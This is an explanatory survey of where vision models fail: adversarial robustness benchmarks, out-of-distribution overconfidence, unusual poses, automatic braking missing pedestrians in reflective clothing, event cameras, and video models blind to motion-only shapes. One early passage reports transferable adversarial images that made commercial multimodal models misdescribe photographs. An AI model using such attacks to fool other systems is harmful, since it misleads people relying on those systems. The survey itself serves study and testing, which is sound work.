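Nobody can try every allowed change to an image, so researchers estimate robust accuracy by running strong attacks and counting the images the model still classifies correctly. The estimate is an upper bound, because a better attack might succeed on more of them. One network in the 2025 study of one-step training scored 51.31% under a common attack but 42.43% under AutoAttack, a fixed combination of several attacks. According to *Auto-ART*, AutoAttack's developers retested more than 50 defended models and found that earlier tests had overstated the robust accuracy of most of them by more than 10 percentage points.

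RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and limits changes to 8/255, or about 3% of the brightness range. In a 2024 copy of its table, reproduced in *Initial Query*, the best network classified 93.27% of unaltered images correctly and 71.07% under attack, so it misclassified more than a quarter of the attacked images. It had trained on 50 million synthetic images in addition to the real ones. Later entries may have beaten it. Smaller networks do much worse, and one in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reached 46.95% on the same test.

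More data and larger networks improve adversarial robustness, but probably only up to a limit. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes earlier work in which robustness on CIFAR-10 grew with both and then levelled off near 90%, partly because some of the altered images also fool people. The top network of 2024 was far below that level. In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues judged that networks were still nowhere near as robust as human vision after a decade of work.

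Multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, remain vulnerable to adversarial examples. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows altered photographs that were submitted to GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 through their ordinary web pages. All three models described a panda as a dog and, when shown a pizza, described elephants and their surroundings. Attacks of this kind don't need access to a model's weights, because they rely on changes that transfer from one model to another. This suggests that models from different companies share at least some fragile features.

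The showcase examples don't give a success rate, and some are only partial successes. When a photograph of a bird was altered towards scissors, for example, the models' descriptions shifted towards metallic or scissor-like features. Published rates for such attacks depend on how closely a description must match the attacker's target to count as a success. A paper cited in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) claims in its title a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) also claims high transferability to frontier models. The titles don't specify how the researchers chose their images or counted a success, so the claims show that these models can fail but are hard to compare with the figures for CIFAR-10.

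### What a successful search proves

One altered image that causes a network to fail is enough to refute the claim that the network resists all changes within the limit. Failing to find such an image does not prove the claim, because another search method might succeed. Only a mathematical proof can rule out every such change.

Neither result measures how often the failure occurs when nobody is looking for it. Salvatore and colleagues tested a network that classified 94.78% of ordinary test photographs correctly but had a robust accuracy of 0%, meaning that near every photograph there was an image the network got wrong. Photographs taken without an attacker were almost never among those images.

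For the 10,000-weight filter, for example, random noise would have to shift the score by a hundred times the typical amount to match the aligned change, which will not happen in practice. Goodfellow and colleagues described their altered images as unlikely to occur naturally. But blur, fog and image compression change neighbouring pixels together, so they might push a fragile feature in one consistent direction. Calculations about random noise cannot rule that out. To find out how often such failures happen, researchers have to test the network on images chosen without regard to whether it misclassifies them.

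One altered photograph also doesn't show a blind spot in the strict sense. Images altered by a particular method are a describable class, but they exist only if somebody makes them. For a wildlife camera, that may never happen. People do have a reason to make them for a face-recognition gate or a content filter, and the failure rate then depends on how many people try and how much access they have. Accuracy on ordinary photographs can't predict that rate.

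## Inputs unlike the training data

A network can also fail on an unaltered photograph that differs enough from those it was trained on. An out-of-distribution input is one of a kind that was absent or rare in the training data. It can be a familiar object under new conditions, such as a school bus lying on its side after a crash, and the right answer is still "school bus". It can also be a new kind of object, such as an electric unicycle shown to a network trained before anyone sold them. None of the network's labels is right then, and the best outcome is a warning that the object is unknown.

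An attacker searches for adversarial examples, which stay close to an ordinary photograph. The image of the overturned bus differs from one of an upright bus in most of its pixels, and nobody chose it for its effect on the network. The distinction is less clear when a researcher searches for a pose that fools a network. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats such searches as a boundary case.

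### Confidence about the unknown

A classifier computes a score for each class, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into confidences that add up to 100%. With two classes that score s₁ and s₂, the confidence in the first is

1 / (1 + e^(s₂ − s₁)).

Scores of (2, 0) give 88% confidence. The same scores multiplied by five, (10, 0), give 99.995%.

The confidence depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of (−8, −10) also give 88%, although both are very low. The formula has no option for "neither", so an object that resembles neither class can get a confident label because it resembles one slightly more than the other.

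Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that confidence can even grow as inputs get further from anything in the training data. Their result covers networks that replace negative values with 0, as most convolutional networks do. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its scores are a linear function of the input. Now multiply an image x by a larger and larger number α. There are finitely many regions and none of them curves inwards, so x eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the score for class k is

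α(vₖ·x) + aₖ,

where vₖ and aₖ stay fixed. The gap between the highest score and the rest grows in proportion to α, and the confidence approaches 100%. This happens for almost every x, as long as no two classes have the same weights v in that region. Dividing all the scores by a constant before applying softmax, a common way to reduce overconfidence, only means that α has to be larger.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to photographs, because pixel values have a maximum, and it doesn't cover vision transformers, whose scores aren't linear within regions. Hein and colleagues also tested valid images by training a network on the CIFAR-10 photographs and showing it images from other sources. They then trained a second version to also spread its confidence evenly over all ten classes when shown random noise, including noise that a search had altered to make the network as confident as possible.

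| Images shown | Average confidence, ordinary training | Average confidence, training with noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 26.3% |
| Photographs of other kinds of object | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 74.5% |
| Random noise | 82.5% | 10.0% |

The ordinary network was less confident about unfamiliar images, but the difference was too small to identify them reliably. A confidence threshold low enough to accept 95% of the CIFAR-10 photographs would also accept 78% of the house numbers. Training with noise fixed most of the problem for house numbers without raising the error rate on CIFAR-10, but it did not help with photographs of other objects.

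*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) gives the network an extra class and proves that this stops confidence from growing without limit far from the training data. The guarantee is of little use for an unknown animal standing in a field, because grass, fur and legs are all close to what the network has learned, so the image isn't far from the data in the sense the guarantee covers.

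### The familiarity hypothesis

Open-set recognition is the task of classifying familiar objects while flagging those from new classes. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes the usual test, in which the system gives every image a familiarity score and researchers check whether images of familiar classes rank above images of new ones. The highest class score before softmax is a simple and effective familiarity score. It keeps information that softmax discards, since class scores of (2, 0) and (−8, −10) give the same softmax confidence but have highest scores of 2 and −8.

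The familiarity hypothesis, proposed in 2022, is that this method works mainly because familiar features are missing from the image, not because the network detects new ones. Suppose the score for "car" is the sum of 3 points for wheels, 3 for windows and 2 for headlights. A car scores 8, while an electric unicycle gets only the 3 points for wheels. The low score shows that the unicycle is unfamiliar, even though nothing in the network responds to the features that make it a unicycle.

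If the hypothesis is right, the system should make two kinds of mistake. It would flag a car with only its windows showing above a wall as a new kind of object, because that car also scores 3. It would fail to flag a unicycle next to a car, because the car alone brings the highest score to 8. This blind spot matters on a road, where new kinds of vehicle usually appear among familiar ones.

The first test of the hypothesis used a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and evaluated on all ten. On average, a photograph from the six training classes activated about ten features above a fixed level, while a photograph from the other four classes activated about six. This agrees with the hypothesis, but the missing features could have been features of the background.

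To check, the researchers trained another network on eight classes, such as birds and trains, and held out seven others, such as cats and buses, to serve as new objects. They blurred the object in each familiar photograph, left the background sharp, and noted which features weakened. The weakened features that normally count towards a class explained nearly all the variation in each photograph's highest class score across 857 photographs of new objects. In the photograph where that score was lowest, these features accounted for 6.2 points of a total drop of about 7.5.

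The prediction about hidden objects was tested on the same photographs. The measure was the probability that a randomly chosen familiar photograph scores higher than a randomly chosen new one. Guessing would give 0.5. This probability was 0.671 with the familiar objects intact and 0.540 with them blurred, so the detector could hardly tell a blurred familiar object from a new one.

On another dataset, training on 80 additional classes raised this probability from 0.757 to 0.886. Photographs of new objects continued to activate fewer features than photographs of familiar ones, so the improved detector apparently still relied on the absence of features.

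A further prediction was that the highest score would beat a method that measures how far an image's features lie from those typical of each class, and it did, by 0.883 to 0.597 on CIFAR-10. This result is weaker support, because the distance method also assumes that features vary in the same way within every class and might have failed for that reason. *GHOST* introduces a later method that models each class separately, without this assumption. It also reports that performance can vary dramatically between classes, so a good average in open-set recognition can hide classes on which a method works badly.

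The experiments make a good case that these fairly small networks detect unfamiliar objects mainly by the absence of familiar features. They don't test the case of the unicycle beside the car, because the researchers removed every photograph with several objects from the blurring experiment. The prediction for that case follows from how the score works, but nobody measured how often it comes true. The researchers suggest finding the objects first and scoring each one separately, which would help only if the object detector also finds the unknown ones.

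Later work looks at new objects that have most of the features of familiar ones. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) describes a "familiarity trap" in which networks tend to confuse new categories with similar ones from training, with high confidence. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* studies attacks that make new objects look familiar to the network or familiar objects look new.

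### Familiar objects in odd poses and places

When the object is familiar and only its surroundings or position are new, a correct label exists, so researchers can measure accuracy. An early large test set of this kind was *ObjectNet* (2019), for which crowd workers used a phone app to photograph everyday objects with varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), it has 50,000 images in 313 categories. Varying the backgrounds removes many of the shortcut features that help on ordinary test sets, and the performance of leading models of the time fell by 40–45%.

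Some of that fall came from the test procedure. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, noted that the original test gave the models whole scenes, which often contained several objects. When he gave them only the labelled object, he recovered about 10–15% of the reported loss, but he concluded that their performance still dropped drastically.

ObjectNet changed background, rotation and viewpoint together, so its results can't show how much each one lowers accuracy. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) had isolated the object's position and rotation by using computer graphics. The researchers rendered 30 detailed 3D models of things found in traffic, such as fire trucks and traffic lights, against a plain background. Inception-v3, a standard Google network, correctly labelled 83% of the images showing the objects in common views. When the researchers placed each object at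 random positions and rotations within the camera's view, the network's accuracy for the median object was only 3.09%.

This figure overstates the effect of rotation, because the random positions also changed the object's distance. Correct answers clustered among the closer objects, and a person might also fail to recognise a tiny fire truck seen from below. Still, a turn of about 8 to 10 degrees was sometimes enough to change a correct answer to a wrong one.

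The network's confidence was typically 0.41 for correct answers and 0.21 for wrong ones. Yet even when its confidence was at least 0.7, it gave the 30 objects 797 different wrong labels.

Of the poses found to fool Inception-v3, 99.4% also fooled ResNet-50. This is weak evidence of a shared weakness if ResNet-50 also fails on about 97% of all poses, because most of the overlap would then be coincidence. It is more telling that adding fooling poses of the 30 objects to the training data did not help much with other objects of the same classes, which means the network had not learned in general what, for example, a fire truck looks like from below.

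Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, changed the setting instead of the pose. They cut an elephant out of one photograph, pasted it into a photograph of a living room and moved it around. The object detector had been trained to find elephants, but it missed this one in many positions and labeled it a chair in another. Adding the elephant also changed the detector's results for objects that the elephant didn't touch. The detector no longer found a cup and a book, and it relabeled a chair as a couch.

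To see how common this was, the researchers moved pasted objects across 29 photographs in five-pixel steps. In 20.6% of positions, the detector's boxes around the original objects no longer matched the earlier ones even loosely. Much of this happened because the pasted object covered original objects. In positions where it covered none, the figure was 4.5%.

Distant objects in an image seem able to interfere with detection. In one photograph, a detector labelled a partly hidden cat a zebra. Blanking out everything outside the box around the cat did not correct the label, but also blanking out the pixels inside the box that were not part of the cat produced the label "cat". Filling the area outside the box with random noise then changed the label to "dog". The detector was evidently using features from the surroundings to classify the cat. The elephant's strange location may not be the only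 reason the detector missed it, however, because pasting also leaves unnaturally sharp edges that could have affected detection.

### Newer models

Later networks are much better at recognizing rotated objects. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) cites a failure rate of 14.5% on random rotations for a very large version of EfficientNet. This rate isn't directly comparable with the 97% for Inception-v3, because the objects and their placement differed.

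Ollikka and colleagues rendered 51 kinds of object, upright and rotated, without a background. Each of the 147 images came with two possible labels, so guessing would score 50%. People with unlimited viewing time got 98.9% of the rotated objects right, and the best of five vision networks got 70.1%. Among the vision-language models, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7%, while versions of Claude and GPT-4 did clearly worse on rotated objects than on upright ones.

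The researchers had chosen nearly half of the rotated images because EfficientNet got them wrong, which might have been unfair to other networks. But on the rotated images that EfficientNet got right, people still scored nearly 100% and the best network 82%. So the gap was real, but Gemini's score shows that not every model had it, even in 2024. The experiment can't show whether Gemini learned something general about rotation or had just seen more objects from odd angles.

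*Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tested how well encoders label the parts of a scene from viewpoints that differ from the reference views. DINOv3 was generally the best, and DINOv3, DINOv2 and CLIP held up better than SigLIP2 and TIPS under extreme changes of viewpoint. But for coat racks and guitar stands, DINOv3 became one of the worst when the change was extreme. If those two classes are typical of thin, branching objects, an encoder can be robust on average and still do poorly on such shapes.

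Two tests from 2026 measure how well vision-language models reason about rotation. In one, from *Rotated, but How Far?*, nine open models were 84.2% accurate at detecting whether an object had rotated. When they had to choose a rough angle, they scored 39.2%, compared with 33.3% for guessing and 88.9% for people. Proprietary models did better, but they were also worse at choosing the angle than at detecting rotation.

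*4MT-VLM* (2026) tests whether models can match a scene with a view of it from another direction. Guessing scores 25%. None of the fourteen open-weight models scored above 31%, and larger models did no better. Accuracy rose from 30% to 75% between the smallest and largest versions of Qwen2.5-VL when the viewpoint stayed the same, but fell from 29% to 20% when it changed. GPT-5.6 Luna, a proprietary model, scored between 15% and 75% when the viewpoint changed.

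A model can fail these tests and still recognise a fire truck from any angle, so these failures don't contradict Gemini's earlier result. But they show that strong performance on ordinary views is weak evidence of how well a model handles three-dimensional space.

### Reflective clothing and automatic brakes

In cars on sale, a change of appearance can have physical consequences. Many cars can brake automatically for pedestrians, which reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% according to *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers. Earlier IIHS work found the benefit in daylight but not at night, so two of the institute's researchers tested whether street lighting or more visible clothing would help.

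In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) drove three 2023 car models at 40 km/h towards an adult-sized mannequin crossing the road. The mannequin wore black, white, black with a reflective jacket, or black with reflective strips. The strips ran along the limbs and joints, where they help human drivers recognise the movement of a walking person. Kidd and Spivey ran the tests without added light and with light towers adding 10 or 20 lux.

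The Subaru Forester hit the mannequin in 2% of trials, the Honda CR-V in 84% and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%. Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed at all for the mannequin with strips. In the dark with low beams, the Honda did not slow for plain black clothing either, so its result there doesn't show whether the strips had any effect. But the Mazda cut its speed by 30% for plain black clothing in those conditions, and the Honda slowed somewhat for plain black or white clothing under street lighting. In both cases, adding the strips eliminated the response.

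AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) followed up by testing four newer cars with the full high-visibility outfit of American road workers, a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective bands. Each car made five runs at the same speed in each condition. The table shows how many of the five night-time runs ended without a collision.

| Car | Ordinary clothing | High-visibility clothing |
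|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord (2024) | 2 | 0 |
| Toyota Camry (2025) | 5 | 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu (2025) | 1 | 3 |
| Tesla Model 3 (2025) | 4 | 5 |

The Accord gave no warning and did not brake in any of the five runs with high-visibility clothing, but responded in three of the five runs with ordinary clothing. With so few runs, all three responses would fall among the ordinary-clothing runs about one time in twelve even if clothing made no difference. The result is more believable because the CR-V, another Honda, had behaved similarly in the IIHS test. The other three cars did as well or better with the high-visibility clothing, so reflective material does not generally make such systems fail.

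Both tests changed the clothing and kept the car, speed and crossing the same, so they are good evidence that clothing can affect whether some cars brake. But they don't show which stage of the system failed. Headlights reflecting off the strips might overexpose the camera and prevent it from recording a clear outline. Or the camera might record the strips well, but an encoder trained on few such images might not respond to bright lines moving in the dark. Or the system might detect something but reject it as not being a person.

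Kidd, quoted by Carrier Management (2025), said that the moving strips "probably confounded their sensors", but according to the same article, the reason is unclear. In their paper, Kidd and Spivey leave open whether the hardware is inadequate or the detection algorithms are too brittle.

In AAA's tests, the Accord stopped in time in all five daytime runs with the high-visibility outfit, so its system can recognise a person dressed that way. The failure seems to require darkness and headlights as well as the clothing. An overexposed camera could produce this pattern, and so could training data with many road workers by day and hardly any by night. Only the gap in training data would make the reflective pedestrian an out-of-distribution input. Telling the two explanations apart would require the camera's recordings and some knowledge of the manufacturer's training data.

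## Detectors that need change, and models that miss motion

The mannequin in reflective strips was crossing the road when the cars failed to brake for it. Other systems detect a person who is walking but lose them once they stand still, because the sensor or software responds only to change. Many models that answer questions about video have the opposite problem, recognising objects visible in a single frame but not a shape that only motion reveals.

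### Event cameras

An ordinary camera measures the brightness of every pixel at fixed intervals. In an event camera, each pixel works independently and stores the brightness I(t₀) at its last event. It produces a new event at time t when

|log I(t) − log I(t₀)| > ε,

where ε is a threshold. The event consists of the time, the pixel's position and a sign for whether brightness rose or fell. Because of the logarithm, only the ratio of the two brightness levels matters. A rise from 1 to 10 lux has about the same effect as one from 100 to 1,000, as Cao, Galor and colleagues (2024), in *Noise2Image*, explain. If ε is 0.2, a pixel fires when its brightness rises by 22% or falls by 18%.

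When the camera, scene and lighting stay the same, the difference between I(t) and I(t₀) is zero, so the sensor produces no events at any threshold above zero. A stationary object is therefore lost at the sensor, the first of the four stages, whereas a frog's optic nerve keeps signalling a stationary edge.

Moving the camera restores most of the scene, but not all of it. He, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Microsaccade-inspired Event Camera for Robotics* that a camera moving horizontally records nothing at horizontal edges, because sliding an edge along its own length leaves the brightness at each pixel unchanged. A robot turning on the spot could therefore record the sides of a doorway but miss the step in front of it.

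In practice, a still scene does produce some events, because photons arrive at random. Suppose a pixel receives λ photons on average in a short interval. The actual count varies around λ with a standard deviation of √λ, and so did the count at the last event. Cao and colleagues calculate the probability that the new count exceeds the old one by enough to trigger an event:

p = Φ(−√λ · (e^ε − 1) / √(1 + e^(2ε))),

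where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With ε = 0.2, p is 8% for a pixel that receives 100 photons on average and 0.25% for one that receives 400. Dark areas therefore produce more noise than bright ones. The trend reverses in very dim light, where the pixel's circuit smooths out fluctuations, and in bright daylight most noise comes from leaking current instead.

Software usually deletes these events. It checks whether neighbouring pixels fired at about the same time, as they would if an edge had moved past, and discards any event that stands alone.

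### Background subtraction

The car-park software tallied the colours at each pixel. A simpler form of background subtraction keeps a running average B of each pixel's brightness and updates it with each new frame I:

new B = (1 − α)B + αI.

The software treats a pixel as part of an object if I and B differ by more than a threshold. Suppose someone whose clothes are 100 brightness steps lighter than the wall behind them stops walking. Each update closes a fraction α of the gap between the average and the clothes, so after n frames the difference is

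100(1 − α)ⁿ.

With an update rate α of 0.05, the difference is 95 after one frame, 25.03 after 27 and 23.8 after 28. If the threshold is 25, the software stops detecting the person after 28 frames, or just over a second at 25 frames per second. It stops detecting someone only 40 steps lighter than the wall after 10 frames. Researchers call this the sleeping-person problem, a name from a 1999 paper by Toyama and colleagues.

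The software makes the opposite error when the person walks away. By frame 28 the average has moved 76 steps towards the clothes, so the bare wall now differs from it by 76, and for the next 22 frames the software reports an object where there is none.

A slower update keeps the person detectable for longer, but it also prolongs false alarms when the lighting changes. The table shows how many frames the software takes to lose a stopped person of contrast 100, and how many it takes to stop detecting a wall as an object after the wall brightens by 30 steps.

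| Update rate | Stopped person disappears after | False alarm from lighting ends after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 28 frames | 4 frames |
| 0.005 | 277 frames | 37 frames |
| 0.0005 | 2,772 frames | 365 frames |

Designers can also stop updating the average wherever the software has found an object. The sleeping person then stays detected, but so does a moved chair, for as long as it remains in its new place. Designers of car radar face a similar choice about stationary objects.

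As with the parked car, the loss happens at the third stage, so a detector that examined frames one at a time could still find the person.

### Fading in the human eye

Human vision also depends on change. Blood vessels in front of the retina cast shadows on it, but people rarely notice these shadows because they move with the eye and always fall on the same cells. The image of an outside object would fade too if it stayed in one place on the retina. Small involuntary eye movements normally prevent this, even when a person stares at one point. Each movement shifts the edges in the image onto different cells, which respond to the change.

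The largest of these movements are called microsaccades. According to He and colleagues, people cannot keep perceiving static objects without them. They take this claim from vision research and do not test it. Since the eye also makes smaller movements, the fading of a perfectly steady image doesn't show that microsaccades in particular are necessary.

It is also hard to tell at which stage the fading happens. Light from the object still reaches the retina, so the signal could weaken in the light-sensitive cells, which would be a loss at the sensor, or further along, which would be a loss in encoding. We can't tell which from a person's report that the image has faded.

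### Recovering a still scene

He and colleagues copied the principle by spinning a wedge-shaped prism in front of an event camera. The prism bends incoming light by a fixed angle, so as it turns, the whole image moves round a small circle. Twice per turn, the image moves at right angles to any given edge. A sensor measures the prism's angle, and software uses that angle to shift each event back to where it would have been without the prism. To test feature tracking, the team used a 1° wedge that turned 12 times a second.

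To measure the effect, they recorded a scene with edges in many directions and calculated how densely the events were packed around each event. The variance of this density was 0.196 with the prism and 0.425 with a standard event camera, so the recording depended less on how the camera moved. This variance measures how even the recording is, and is weak evidence of how many objects a robot would miss. The system also tracked corners in the scene for substantially longer, which is more useful for a robot. In rare cases, the camera's own motion cancels the prism's, and part of the picture fades again.

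Polizzi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *VibES*, used simpler hardware, an off-centre weight on a motor, which shakes the camera inside a foam-wrapped case. A point at height v in the image then appears at

v′ = v + A cos(ωt + φ).

The software tracks a few textured patches, works out the frequency ω from their movement, estimates A and φ, and subtracts the cosine term from the events. It needs no sensor to measure the motion. But A depends on distance, so an object half as far away shakes twice as much in the image. Unless the method tracks several regions separately, it assumes that everything in the scene is at the same distance. That assumption suits the flat patterns that the researchers moved in front of the camera with a robot arm better than it would suit a street, where objects are at different distances.

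In those tests, VibES produced better edges and reconstructed images than the same camera without vibration. Without vibration, the images were worst when the pattern stopped or moved slowly. Polizzi and colleagues also ran their software on recordings from the prism camera and report that it removed the added motion equally well.

Cao and colleagues' method, Noise2Image, recovers still scenes without adding any motion. It uses the noise events that other software deletes. The rate of these events depends on brightness, so the number at a pixel is a clue to how bright that part of the scene is. The noise rates they measured at different light levels matched their model well once they had fitted its parameters.

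The same count can fit two brightness levels because the trend reverses in very dim light. The researchers therefore count rises and falls separately, which narrows down the brightness, and use a neural network to turn the counts into a picture. They trained it on recordings of 754 portraits shown on a monitor and also tested it on 100 varied images and on live scenes. They report photo-realistic results, but the network resolves ambiguities with patterns learned from other pictures, so a convincing detail in its output may not have been in the scene. The noise model also doesn't cover bright daylight.

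Noise2Image shows that even a still object leaves a faint trace in an event camera's output in dim or moderate light, but the noise filter removes it. Adding motion is still a more direct way for a robot to detect the object, because it produces events at the object's edges.

### Shapes that only motion reveals

A video of random speckle can contain a word that no single frame shows. Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Time Blindness*, made such videos to test vision-language models. For a word or an object, the program:

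1. draws the shape as a mask, which stays still throughout the video;
2. fills the inside of the mask with one random pattern of black and white dots, N₁, and the outside with another, N₂;
3. moves the two patterns in opposite directions from frame to frame.

If the patterns move vertically at speed v, the pixel at (x, y) in frame t is

N₁(x, y + vt) inside the mask and N₂(x, y − vt) outside it.

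The word and its background look like the same kind of speckle in any one frame, so the word disappears when someone pauses the video. People see it in motion because the visual system groups dots that move together. The set has 210 videos of words, 184 of objects and 57 of moving scenes. For the moving scenes, the researchers converted real footage into depth maps, then moved the dots where the map's values fell within a chosen range and kept the other dots still.

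Six people watched every video and typed what they saw. They identified 98.9% of the words, 98.2% of the objects and 94.3% of the moving scenes, for an overall score of 98%. All 29 models in the results, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0%. They still scored 0% when GPT-4o judged the answers and accepted synonyms and partial matches, so strict marking does not explain the scores. Qwen models kept answering "clock" or "coffee cup" whatever the video contained.

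### What the controls rule out

The prompts told the models that the content was visible only through changes over time. More detailed prompts, which asked them to look for boundaries between regions moving in opposite directions, made no difference.

The researchers also varied the frame rate. People scored 95.6% at 30 frames per second, 59.4% at 10 and 0% at 1, while the four models in this test scored 0% at every rate. A low frame rate in the video therefore doesn't explain the models' failure. But a model can receive 30 frames per second and process only a sample of them, and a person who saw only one frame per second would have failed too.

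In the most informative control, the researchers made the hidden motion visible by estimating the dots' movement with a classical, non-neural algorithm and drawing the boundaries between differently moving regions onto the frames. GPT-4o's score rose from 0% to 59.1%, and that of Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model, rose to 51.5%. So the videos contained enough information, fairly simple software could extract it, and the models could often name the shape once it was visible in a frame. Scores for the moving scenes reached only 3.5% and 1.8%, because limbs and other parts that moved in different directions broke up the boundaries.

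Upadhyay and colleagues blame the models' architecture. Most such models encode the content of each frame, then combine the results over time. Finding the word requires comparing the positions of individual dots in successive frames. An encoder that responds to objects and textures might give nearly the same output for any field of speckle. The word would then be lost at the second stage, encoding, because the dots' positions would no longer be available to compare.

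The training experiments are weaker support for this explanation than they seem. Two models still scored 0% after training on as many as 1,100 of the videos. The researchers also trained two encoders, DINOv3 and the video encoder V-JEPA 2, just to tell whether a video contained a hidden shape. The supplement to *Time Blindness* (2026) reports that they reached 52% to 56% accuracy on the training videos, where guessing would give 50%. Large networks can often memorise the labels of a hundred training examples without learning any general rule, so such low accuracy on the training videos may point to a problem with the training procedure.

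Image size could be another problem. The original videos are 960×540 pixels, with dots one to three pixels wide, and the encoders received 256×256 clips. If the researchers shrank the videos instead of cropping them, most dots became smaller than a pixel and much of the motion was lost before encoding began. The experiments show that these models fail, but they don't show that similar networks could never learn the task.

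Other programs can group moving dots. *Time Blindness* cites a study in which a model of motion processing in the cortex matched people at separating dots from a moving background, while 40 deep networks for estimating motion failed. *GenMatter* (2026) describes a program designed to find objects by grouping matter that moves together. Across 27 moving-dot videos, its accuracy correlated closely with people's (r² = 0.86).

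### Models of 2026

*Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same difficulty in newer models. It introduces 600 puzzles that websites could use to tell people from bots. Each is a three-second looping video of moving dots that hide four characters, a rotating object or a human action, with six possible answers. People chose correctly 99.6% of the time. The AI agents tested operated a web browser and ran on models such as GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The best agent scored 16.8%, when guessing would give 16.7%.

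However, the agents worked from screenshots. An agent that takes one every few seconds has no record of the motion, so the shape is lost before the model processes anything. The researchers also made a version without the background dots and concluded that the moving camouflage was the main source of difficulty, not the browser or the answer format. But without the background, a single screenshot can show the characters, so this version doesn't test whether the agents had enough frames to detect motion. The result is a fair measure of how these agents would do on a website, but we can't infer much from it about what the underlying models could perceive in a full video.

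Models lose information when they sample frames from ordinary videos. *Moment-Video* (2026) tests them on events that last only a moment. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 36.3% of questions correctly with eight frames per second and 26.9% with one, and GPT-5.4 scored 29.8% and 20.4%. In *Lost in Motion* (2026), models read the needle of a moving gauge. Some readings stayed flat and then jumped, probably because the model detected the movement only when it processed the next sampled frame. Gemini still answered most *Moment-Video* questions incorrectly at eight frames per second, so skipped frames explain only part of the errors.

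When objects are plainly visible, the best models do use the order of frames. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested models on the direction of movement, reversible actions and the order of events. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.2% right and GPT-5.1 63.7%, compared with 35.1% for guessing. With shuffled frames, a single frame or no video, Gemini's score fell to between 41% and 44%, so it must have relied on how the scene changed.

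Larger models are not automatically better at detecting changes over time. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) inserted errors into videos, including shuffled frames and reversed actions. The largest version of Qwen2.5-VL detected 56.2% of spatial errors, such as an inserted object, compared with 19.3% for a version a tenth of its size, but both detected fewer than 3% of temporal errors.

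Some models misjudge direction even when a single object moves across a plain background. In *Which Way Did It Move?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a shape such as a yellow circle was moving left, right, up or down. LLaVA-Video-7B, an open model, was right 27.6% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 53.5% of the time.

To find where LLaVA-Video lost the direction of motion, Lee and colleagues trained linear classifiers to read it from the model's internal numbers. The classifiers were 99.8% accurate on the encoder's output and about 95% accurate at the position where the model forms its answer. The model had encoded the direction but did not connect it to the right option, so the failure occurred at the third stage.

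One reason may be that few training examples require this connection. The researchers estimate that direction matters in at most 0.91% of the examples in one large set of training videos. After they trained the model on 100,000 synthetic videos, without changing its encoder, it scored 99.7% on new videos of the same simple kind. It did worse on videos of cut-out photographs of objects moving over natural backgrounds, where the internal signal for direction was weaker. Training it further to predict the object's movement from the differences between frames raised accuracy on these videos by 11.5 percentage points.

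This result is consistent with the explanation in *Time Blindness* that models fail on speckle videos at the encoding stage. An encoder that only records a yellow circle's position in each frame supplies everything needed to work out its direction, but a word made of moving speckle has no visible position in any frame. *Motion-as-Prompt* (2026) found that drawing an object's path onto the frames improved GPT-5.5's answers to questions about moving and colliding objects. Both these paths and the boundaries drawn on the speckle make motion visible in individual frames, and both require separate software to detect the motion first.

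## Why driver-assistance systems hit stationary vehicles

A car's radar detects motion directly, because an object's speed relative to the car changes the frequency of its echo. This makes radar good at following moving traffic. But a stopped car and a bridge over the road have the same speed, so radar can't distinguish them by speed. Cars with driver-assistance systems have driven at over 70 mph (113 km/h) into vehicles stopped in their lane without braking.

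### How radar measures closing speed

A radar sends out radio waves and records the echoes. Car radars commonly work at about 77 GHz, where each wave is 3.9 mm long. When a car approaches an object at speed v, the round trip to the object and back gets shorter by 2v every second. The radar therefore receives 2v/λ more waves per second than it sends out, where λ is the wavelength. This difference in frequency is the Doppler shift:

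f = 2v / λ.

At 72 mph, or 32.2 metres per second, the round trip shortens by 64.4 m every second. Dividing 64.4 by 0.0039 gives a shift of about 16,500 cycles per second, or 16.5 kHz. The table shows what a car at this speed would measure for several objects straight ahead.

| Object | Closing speed | Doppler shift |
|---|---|---|
| Car going the same way at 60 mph | 12 mph | 2.8 kHz |
| Stopped car | 72 mph | 16.5 kHz |
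| Overpass | 72 mph | 16.5 kHz |
| Oncoming car at 60 mph | 132 mph | 30.3 kHz |

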